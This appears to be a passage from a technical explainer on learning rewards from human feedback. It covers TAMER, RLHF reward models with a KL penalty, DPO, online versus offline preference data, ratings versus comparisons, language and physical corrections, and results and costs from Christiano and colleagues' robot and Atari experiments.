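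They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. This means calculating how much each possible answer would narrow down the candidate reward functions, then weighting the results by how likely each answer is. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that constructs new pairs of trajectories so that each answer rules out as many candidates as possible, but the system has to do more computation before it can ask anything.

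### Acting directly on a trainer's signals

In TAMER, the method with which Knox and Stone let people train Tetris players by pressing two keys, a judgment reaches the program's behaviour by a shorter route. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in situation s. At every time step it does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal h since the last step.
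2. If so, it subtracts its prediction from h and adjusts Ĥ to make this error smaller.
3. It predicts the signal for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the program predicted 0.2 for placing a Tetris piece and the trainer's key press counts as 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction for similar placements goes up. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as the sum of the squared errors,

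loss = Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

over all the signals so far. There is no separate policy to train, because the predictions already determine what the program does next.

TAMER also leaves out the sum of future rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to work out which earlier action led to a much later reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already done this. A Tetris player who sees a piece block a deep gap knows it will cause trouble later and can punish the move at once. The program therefore only has to find the action the trainer will approve of now. It also doesn't need to try random actions if the trainer knows the alternatives, because repeated disapproval of one action eventually makes another look better.

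Human reactions are slow compared with a simulation. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a key press comes just as an action ends, the four latest actions receive these shares of the credit:

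| Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The most recent action gets nothing because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet.

A trainer's silence is harder to interpret than an explicit signal. When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER makes no update, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped because the program was doing well. Other systems count silence as a reward of zero. In an experiment reported by Zhang and colleagues, what trainers meant by silence depended on what their instructions had said about it, so no single rule will suit every group of trainers.

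Approval is ambiguous too. TAMER uses it as a rating of the action alone, regardless of how the program has been behaving. But trainers may praise a clumsy program for a modest improvement and stop praising the same action once it has become routine. A later method, COACH, uses approval as a measure of whether an action was better or worse than the program's current behaviour, and makes that action more or less likely accordingly. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests with simulated feedback showed that whether these algorithms settle on good behaviour depends critically on whether the feedback has the meaning they were designed for.

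Knox and Stone's programs used simple models with features chosen by hand. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to a deep neural network that learned to play an Atari bowling game from the images on the screen. Nine people each practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. After this training, the programs matched or beat their trainers' own scores.

### Language models and the charge for drifting

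For a language model, the prompt replaces the situation and the response replaces the action. Lambert describes the basic method in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The first step usually involves training on example answers that people have written.

The reward model is usually a language model as well. Developers take a trained network and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then train the network on pairs of responses with the same Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. The reward model gives a reward only once, at the end of the response, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate which words raised it.

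Bai and colleagues collected comparisons during conversations. A paid worker wrote a message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers dropped any comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest degree of preference, and counted the rest equally. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the *more* harmful one. These conversations grew steadily worse, so the data contained plenty of behaviour to avoid but few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have workers choose the better response instead.

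The reward model makes it possible to train the language model on prompts that no rater has seen. Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from its earlier data and used a language model to generate another 369,000.

All this practice creates a risk. The reward model learned from the kind of text that earlier models produced, and its scores may mean little for text of a very different kind. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

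total reward = r − β × D

Here r is the reward model's score, β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy differs from the starting one. If π(y) is the probability that the new policy gives to a response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, then D is the average of

ln (π(y) / π₀(y))

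over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two are identical. It becomes large if the new policy often produces responses that the starting model would almost never have given.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a brief one and a detailed one. The starting model gives the detailed one 20 percent of the time. The reward model scores the detailed response 1 and the brief one 0, and β is 1.

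| Policy | Average score | D | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed 20% of the time (starting model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Detailed 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Always detailed | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |

The best policy is close to the one in the middle row. In general, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). With a weak penalty, such as β = 0.1, it would choose the detailed response more than 99.9 percent of the time. The effect of a human judgment on the final model therefore depends partly on β, which the developer chooses.

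Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. D was typically below 100 in their training, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 raises the chance of being preferred from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. They suspected the penalty might have been unnecessary. Most of the restraint on the policy must have come from elsewhere, for instance from their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update.

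### Leaving out the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the rule for the best policy under a KL penalty. That rule gives the policy if the rewards are known, but it also works backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, then the reward of a response y must be

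r(y) = β ln (π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What is left contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Writing w for the response that the rater preferred and l for the other, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ( β ln (π(w) / π(l)) − β ln (π₀(w) / π₀(l)) )

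where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give the loss in this form, summed over all comparisons, with a different letter for β.

In the example with two responses, suppose a rater prefers the detailed one. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the two terms cancel. The predicted chance is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the detailed response from 20 to 40 percent, the expression in the brackets becomes

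ln (0.4 / 0.6) − ln (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.98

The predicted chance rises to 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.32. The implied reward gap is almost exactly 1, which led to the same policy in the previous example, but this time nobody trained a reward model.

With only this one comparison, the loss would keep falling as the detailed response became more likely. Disagreement between raters prevents this. If 73 out of 100 raters preferred the detailed response and 27 preferred the brief one, the total loss would be lowest when the model gave the detailed response about 40 percent of the time.

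DPO is simpler and needs fewer resources than the full procedure. Kim and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a separate reward model as resource-intensive and sensitive to implementation details. But in its basic form, DPO learns only from the pairs that people have judged. A developer with a reward model can have the policy respond to hundreds of thousands of additional prompts, then score all the responses without more human judgments.

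### Live, in rounds or all beforehand

The methods also differ in when people give their judgments. In TAMER, the trainer judges the program as it runs, and a key press can affect the next action. The trainer can react to each new mistake and stop when the program is good enough, but has to be present throughout, and the program can't learn faster than a person can watch. According to Knox and Stone's instructions, the Tetris trainers practised for about ten minutes before a session of about 15 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to ask of a trainer, but a policy that needs 900 hours of play would require far too much.

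Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training without pausing the policy's learning. Updating a large language model after each comparison would be too expensive, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches. In each round, the developers update the model using all the preferences collected so far, have it respond to new prompts, and collect preferences between pairs of responses.

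Bai and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the data contained too few good responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the same explanation, that the first reward model learns from the outputs of a model that hasn't improved yet. So roughly once a week for about five weeks in 2022, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they gave the workers several versions of the model at once.

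Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer comparisons were more useful. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. They trained another on the same number, split equally among responses from the original model, the weekly models, and an intermediate method that generated several responses, usually 16, and used an early reward model to select among them. Everything else was the same, and workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful, but the mixture doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the workers may have become better at judging as the project went on.

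Rounds of training don't have to build on the previous policy. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers recorded people giving instructions to an agent and annotated the recordings. They used the annotated recordings to train a reward model and a new agent, which they then tested with people in the same way. The second round kept the earlier judgments and added 66,000 recordings. In each round, the reward model and the agent started again from an earlier agent that had learned by imitating people.

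Collecting all the judgments beforehand is the simplest arrangement, and the usual one for DPO. Developers can check, reuse and share the data, and no one has to wait for raters during training. But the raters never see what the model does as a result of their answers. Christiano and colleagues also tried this, and some of their policies learned bizarre behaviour.

### Fresh and fixed data in theory

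Kim and colleagues worked out mathematically how much difference fresh comparisons can make. Their explanation depends on coverage, which is roughly how well the responses in the data represent those the ideal policy would give. Suppose the starting model gives a really good response to a prompt once in 100 attempts. Only about 2 percent of random pairs will contain one, and the other 98 percent will provide little information about what "really good" looks like. If a first round of training raises the rate to one in ten, 19 percent of the next pairs will contain one. The same number of judgments then provides more information, which improves the next model and therefore the next set of pairs.

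With fixed data this never happens. In the hardest cases, Kim and colleagues proved, any method that learns only from the starting model's responses needs a number of comparisons proportional to

C / ε²

where ε (epsilon) is the error that remains and C is a number that is larger when the starting model has poor coverage. For DPO with fresh data in each round, they proved that a number proportional to

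C × ln(1/ε)

is enough. To halve the error with fixed data, a developer needs four times as many comparisons. With fresh data, each further round of the same size cuts the error by a constant factor. For an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ln(1/ε) is about 4.6, though the formulas leave out constants, so the ratio between these numbers isn't a forecast of real savings.

The proofs assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy has a simple mathematical form that can represent the ideal, and that every round is large enough. If the first round is too small, the improvement may never start. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on language models, DPO with fresh data did better than DPO with fixed data and kept improving from round to round. This result agrees in direction with Anthropic's experiment, where real people made the choices.

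However, because fresh human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, many developers who want new judgments in every round get them from another AI model. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on the signals of one AI judge can lead to overfitting. They also propose a method that needs fewer rounds. Before training, it calculates which pairs of responses would be most informative and adds them to pairs from the current model. Under the assumptions of their theory, two rounds are enough, which would be much easier to organise with human raters than new comparisons every week.

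## Should people compare, score or correct?

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, as does a yes-or-no answer. It shows which clip the rater thinks is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rater who sees two poor clips can choose the better one but can't report that both are bad.

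A score on a five-point scale carries up to 2.3 bits, and the rater only has to watch one clip. If a rater sorts 100 clips into five classes of 20, every clip in a higher class is rated above every clip in a lower one, which gives the order of 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A hundred comparisons give the order of 100 pairs directly, plus any that follow from them.

People can also point out what to change, in words or by pushing a robot's arm.

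| | What the person does | What the system can learn | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | Which one is better | By how much, and whether either is good |
| Score | Rates one clip | Roughly how good it is | What the rater's scale means |
| Remark | Describes a change, such as "move farther from the stove" | Which feature matters, and in which direction | How far to go |
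| Physical correction | Pushes the robot onto a better path | A better version of one part of the movement | Why it is better |

A score carries more information than a comparison, but the extra information is useful only if raters use the scale consistently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots and chose how many classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12, and some people put only one clip in a class. A person's standards can also rise as the robot improves, so that an early 4 indicates worse performance than a later 4. In a comparison, the person judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard.

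### Comparisons against true scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially for the robot tasks. To test which kind of judgment is easier to learn from when the rater makes no mistakes, they also replaced the rater with a program that knew the task's true reward. In one version, the program picked the clip with the higher total reward. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total, and the reward model learned to predict that number.

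Comparisons worked much better than exact totals in the robot tasks, even though the totals contained more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. The reward model was trained to minimize the square of its error. If it misses a total of 900 by 10 percent, that adds 8,100 to the loss, whereas predicting 0 for a total of 3 adds only 9. Training therefore mostly reduces the errors on large totals, and the model may never learn to tell the small ones apart. With comparisons, it only has to get the order right.

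In the Atari games, the researchers had cut every reward down to little more than its sign, so widely varying rewards weren't a problem. Comparisons and scores often led to quite different results there, but neither was consistently better. The experiment is a reason to avoid fine numerical scores when rewards vary widely, but only a weak argument against a coarse scale.

### How long a clip should be

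Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, but they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. A still picture of Hopper in mid-air doesn't show whether it is about to land or fall over.

Longer clips made each comparison more useful but each frame less useful, so the best length depends on how long raters take to judge them. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range, which lasted one to two seconds.

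Short clips may not suit some tasks. In the Atari game Q*bert, a policy trained on human judgments never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing. They found that longer clips were easier to compare in Atari games generally, because longer clips give more context.

### Bad, fair and good

White and colleagues developed a method for learning from coarse scores, called rating-based reinforcement learning. A rater puts each clip into a class such as bad, fair or good, and the system fits a reward model in four steps:

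1. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, counting later ones for less, and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. It sets boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it.
3. It calculates how likely each class is for each clip.
4. It adjusts the reward model to make the classes that the rater chose more likely.

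Suppose a rater calls five clips bad, three fair and two good. The method puts the lower boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest totals, and the upper one halfway between the eighth and ninth. This adapts the classes to each rater's standards, so a strict rater gets a wide "bad" class and a lenient one gets a wide "good" class.

If R is a clip's rescaled total, and B₁ and B₂ are the lower and upper boundaries of a class, the probability of that class is proportional to

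exp(−k (R − B₁)(R − B₂))

where k is larger if the developer expects the ratings to be less noisy. The product in the brackets is negative when R lies between the boundaries, so the class that contains the total gets the highest probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, as it was for comparisons. For a clip with a total of 0.5 and boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7, the numbers are:

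| | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of totals | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Probability if k = 30 | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Loss if the rater chose this class (k = 30) | 2.24 | 0.14 | 3.74 |
| Probability if k = 1 | 33% | 35% | 31% |

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this type of loss ignores the order of the classes, and adds a second model that predicts the rating as a number. The objection is slightly overstated, because the boundaries between classes do make the loss depend on their order. A clip with a total of 0.9 would produce a much larger loss if the rater called it bad than if the rater called it fair.

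### Ratings from programs and from people

White and colleagues first tested the method with simulated ratings on two walking robots, and the best number of classes differed between them. Results for the two-legged Walker improved with more classes, and five or six classes worked better than comparisons. Two or three classes also beat comparisons for the four-legged Quadruped, but adding more made the results worse. One of the researchers then rated clips of a running robot called Cheetah using two to eight classes, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. The researchers thought it was hard to give each of eight classes a clear meaning and apply it consistently.

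They also recruited 20 people who didn't know the tasks. Each person trained either Cheetah, Hopper's backflip or a swimming robot, spending 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. One preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

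The policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three most successful participants in each task, but this is weaker evidence because they selected those people by their results. The study doesn't show that a finer scale helps, because participants had only two classes, so a rating carried at most one bit, the same as a comparison. The results suggest that people can judge one clip as good or bad faster than they can choose between two.

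### Tuning the method

Ratings bring more settings to adjust. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied eight of them, again with simulated ratings. With two classes, changing the activation function, a formula that each unit of the reward model's network applies to its input, raised Cheetah's score from 130 to almost 300. Values of k near 1 worked best in most cases, although the table above shows that they make the classes almost equally likely.

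The simulated rater's strictness also mattered. The Cheetah agent learned best with moderate thresholds for each class, and the best thresholds changed with the number of classes. Developers can set the number of classes, but they can't easily control how strict human raters are. Rose and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, and they ran each setting only a few times, with widely varying results, so their recommended values are a starting point at best.

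Kharyal and colleagues changed the loss itself. In the original method, the most likely total for a class is near the middle of its range, so training pushes all "good" clips towards the same total, even if some are much better than others. They proved that this can rule out the rater's true reward function. Their replacement, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference:

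((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67

This needs no boundaries, and raters can add or merge classes as they go.

With simulated ratings, R4 ended with higher returns than the earlier rating method and three comparison methods in four of six robot tasks. Each method had the same number of judgments, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips for the comparisons. The simulated rater's classes changed as the robot improved, to imitate how people adjust their standards. But its ratings came directly from the task's true reward, so they contained no errors.

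The test with eight human participants is more realistic. R4 learned faster from their ratings than the earlier rating method did and reached higher returns, even though the participants used the scale differently. They rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they didn't give comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether comparisons would have worked better.

Developers could also use ratings without a reward model. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes steering the policy away from rated clips, and further from those with lower ratings.

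### What does "better" mean?

The Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards in each clip, a sum called the partial return, so researchers who use it assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total. But a rater may instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions, including decisions that lead to reward after the clip ends. That preference depends on regret, the amount of reward that the choices in the clip have made impossible to collect.

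Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a small vehicle that loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts each clip five moves from the goal. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal.

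| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best reward still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return, but clip B has no regret. The formula gives A an 88 percent chance of being preferred if people judge by partial return, and B a 98 percent chance if they judge by regret. When a rater picks B and the algorithm assumes partial return, it has to fit the choice by changing the rewards it estimates inside the clips, for instance by undervaluing coins.

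Partial return also depends on luck. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was probably still a bad decision. Neither issue matters much for most chatbot training, where the rater judges a single complete response with no later steps. Both would matter more for raters who judge part of a long task.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier research found that regret matches people's choices better than partial return does. Most algorithms still assume partial return, which is simpler. To calculate regret, an algorithm must find the best behaviour under every reward function it considers.

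### Teaching people to judge the way the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people rate instead of changing the algorithm. Participants first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then compared clips of three moves each. In one experiment, 39 people could see each clip's partial return, 43 could see its regret, and 42 saw neither. People's choices moved towards the number they saw, and the reward functions learned from those choices led to near-optimal driving more often. But a developer who could display these numbers would already know the true reward and wouldn't need raters.

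In the next experiment, ten people learned to calculate the score so far (partial return) and ten learned to calculate the biggest possible final score, which is highest when regret is lowest. They practised with feedback, then each judged 50 pairs of paths without seeing any numbers. Ten others had no such training. The trained groups' choices shifted strongly in the intended direction. However, these groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the effect isn't due to the training alone.

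Training people in regret led to better learned rewards, but training them in partial return led to worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to a known weakness of partial return, which is that comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the absolute level of the rewards. The level matters in this task because a delivery ends at the goal, so a van that earns a positive reward for every move does better if it never arrives. Clips that end early can help to reveal this mistake, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included one.

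Raters may also have to apply what they have learned to a new task. In another experiment, groups of ten trained on the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship. The training in partial return carried over, but the training in regret didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained in regret said they found it harder to stay focused. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return.

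The simplest approach was to change only the question. Nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and nine saw "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return, and the second produced a smaller shift towards regret that could be due to chance. Both wordings led to better learned rewards than the neutral question, although the researchers judged this from graphs and didn't test it statistically.

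These groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or preferring a disastrous outcome. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the untrained group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, or the three groups may have differed in other ways. People who received training also took about twice as long to complete the study.

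### Remarks and pushes

If someone tells a robot to "move farther from the stove", the remark implies that a path farther away would be better and that this change matters more than others the person could have mentioned, such as moving faster. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, by Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), uses both implications. Their system represents movements and remarks as lists of numbers, arranged so that adding a remark to a movement gives an imaginary improved movement. It then trains the reward model to prefer this movement both to the original and to those that other remarks would have produced.

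Ten people used the system to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave 20 remarks in one session and 20 comparisons in another. In a survey, they scored remarks 23.9 percent higher than comparisons on average. Each remark also took 11.3 percent less time, including typing, partly because people only had to watch one movement. But eight of them found comparisons convenient, and only six found remarks convenient. Yang and colleagues also first had to collect 321 movements and match them with descriptions, and the system can only handle remarks about objects that appeared in this data.

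*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "descriptive" for feedback about a particular aspect of behaviour. A physical correction is less explicit, since the robot has to infer what was wrong, but the person doesn't have to describe it. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) let people guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it during part of a movement, or rank its attempts. The system alters the path the person showed it and learns to give the original a higher reward than the altered versions.

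In simulations with six interactions, two of each of the three kinds of feedback worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, again with two interactions of each kind. In one task, the arm came closer to the ideal path than it did with any of three rival systems. In the other two tasks, it came closer than it did with two of them. The rivals also used different learning algorithms, so the simulations are better evidence for mixing kinds of feedback.

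A person who corrects a movement shows a better path from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore rule out more reward functions than corrections or demonstrations. This result concerns what each kind of feedback could reveal in total, so with only six interactions, a physical correction may still be more useful than a comparison.

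### Choosing a form

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), the widest test of these options, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments instead of collecting it from people. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions generally did best and held up well when the researchers added errors. But each simulated description gave the average true reward for a group of similar situations, which a person would find very hard to provide.

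Comparisons make sense when quality has no natural scale, or when many people with different standards contribute to the same data. Both are true of chatbot responses. Coarse ratings suit tasks where one person with little time judges clips of widely varying quality, as in early robot training. These ratings become less useful once most clips receive the same one. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for the finer distinctions, although a rater may then spend longer on each pair.

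Remarks are most useful when a robot's mistakes are easy to name, and corrections are most useful when a person can safely take hold of the robot. Neither helps much with a simulated robot that twists three joints 125 times a second.

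## How well does it work, and how much human time does it take?

The most direct test of a learned reward uses a task that already has a good hand-written one. Researchers train a program on people's judgments without showing it the written reward, then use that reward to score the program. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For comparison, they trained some programs on the written reward and others on the answers of a simulated rater, code that always prefers the clip with the higher written reward. They hoped programs that never saw the written reward would do nearly as well as those trained on it.

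### Eight robot tasks

Training on preference ratings mostly succeeded on the robot tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, average performance was close to that of training on the hand-written reward, though training was less steady. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the programs did slightly better than those trained on the written reward. This is surprising because the simulated rater compared clips using only that reward. Christiano and colleagues think the reward model may have learned a better-shaped version of the written reward. A movement that usually comes before a high reward tends to appear in the preferred clips, so the reward model gives it some reward too, and the policy gets useful feedback earlier.

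Human raters had their clearest success with Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right, where they did much better than the simulated rater. Their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The human raters' advantage therefore came partly from the instructions they were given.

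The other instructions were similarly specific. For Hopper, raters had to judge movement to the right first and use the robot's height to break ties. For Cheetah, the robot had to move right as fast as possible, which is roughly its hand-written reward put into English. These tests show that people can convey a goal that somebody has already worked out, but they are weaker evidence that people can convey goals nobody can put into words.

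The researchers also removed the penalty for hard joint twists from the standard written rewards, because a person watching a clip can't see how hard a joint is twisting. That made the comparison fairer to the raters. But the owner of a real robot might care about wear and electricity use, which a written reward can include even though a rater can't see them.

Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages of five runs. On two tasks, Cheetah and a robot arm called Reacher, one of the researchers did the rating because time was short. On Hopper, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. The pattern across eight tasks is more reliable than the result on any one.

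### Seven Atari games

For the Atari games, contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game. They first played each game for five minutes, since a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't use it.

The results were more mixed, even with the simulated rater. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match the written reward. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, the programs got near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it.

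Human raters usually did about as well as the simulated rater or slightly worse. In many cases, 5,500 human comparisons gave about the same result as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same game may have had different standards. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers could come from a short period of training and cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

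Human and simulated raters gave very different results in two games. One was Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by passing other cars. A program that drives at random hardly ever passes one, so it learns little from the game's score or from a simulated rater that follows the score exactly. Human raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the program trained on their answers beat one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. It did only about as well as a program trained on the score with another algorithm, DQN, so a better algorithm could also have made up for the sparse reward.

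On Q\*bert, the policy trained by people got stuck on the first level and did worse than the one trained by a simulated rater. The short clips may have confused people, while the simulated rater's ratings came directly from the game's reward.

### Hours and dollars

Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would have little benefit, because even if the judgments cost nothing, the total would fall by only a little more than half.

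Asking people to judge short clips rather than whole trajectories reduced the human time needed per judgment. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many judgments as earlier experiments in which people ranked whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

The $36 doesn't include the researchers' own work, such as writing instructions, scheduling contractors and building the rating system. It covers one training run on a game that already has a built-in score. The price matters more for behaviour that has no written reward.

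### The backflip as a comparison

Hopper's backflip is a case of that kind. Less than an hour of rating produced a more elegant flip than a formula that took two hours to write. The formula itself suggests a possible reason for the clumsier result. It multiplies backward spin by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint drive + 0.05 × backward slide

where joint drive measures how hard the robot pushes its joints in the direction they are already turning. Suppose the robot is spinning backwards at 5 radians per second, a little less than one full turn, with its torso 1.2 metres up and the other two terms at zero. Its reward changes as follows:

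| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| As described | 5 × 1.36 = 6.80 |
| Half a metre higher | 5 × 1.51 = 7.55 |
| Same height, joint drive of 5 | 5 × 1.86 = 9.30 |

The hand-written formula gives more than three times as much reward for working the joints as for jumping half a metre higher. It has no term for a clean landing or smooth movement. A person comparing clips can reward both without naming them, and the robot trained on these comparisons learned to land upright and flip again. Nobody tested whether these gaps in the formula caused the clumsiness, and another hour of work on it might have fixed the problem.

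The comparison also has a design weakness. The OpenAI team that judged the flips' elegance included the people who had rated the clips, so one flip had been trained to match its judges' taste. A fairer test would have shown both flips to people outside the team who didn't know which was which.

The same team taught two more behaviours by rating. Cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, again in under an hour. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons. It did this for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted it. Enduro's own score rewards passing, so this example shows how easily people can change a goal with ratings. But the team describes no hand-written rewards to compare against for these two tasks, so the results show that the method works, but not that it works better than writing a reward.

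### Summaries and a formula for scoring them

Writing a reward is much harder for text than for a running robot. Researchers did have an automatic score for summaries, called ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference for a post on the social network Reddit is:

"I'm 28 and want to start gymnastics. Is it too late?"

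A program might write the summary "I'm 28 and want to start gymnastics. It is too late." This contains all 11 words of the reference, so it would get a perfect score on a version of ROUGE that counts single words, even though it answers the question instead of asking it. "Can an adult beginner take up the sport at 28?" is a much better summary but shares only the word "28" with the reference.

In 2020, OpenAI compared ROUGE, an existing formula for scoring summaries, with a reward model trained on people's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People judged the summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than those optimised for ROUGE. This is some of the most direct evidence from language tasks that a learned reward can beat an existing formula. But ROUGE is crude, and the result doesn't show that a more careful formula would also have lost.

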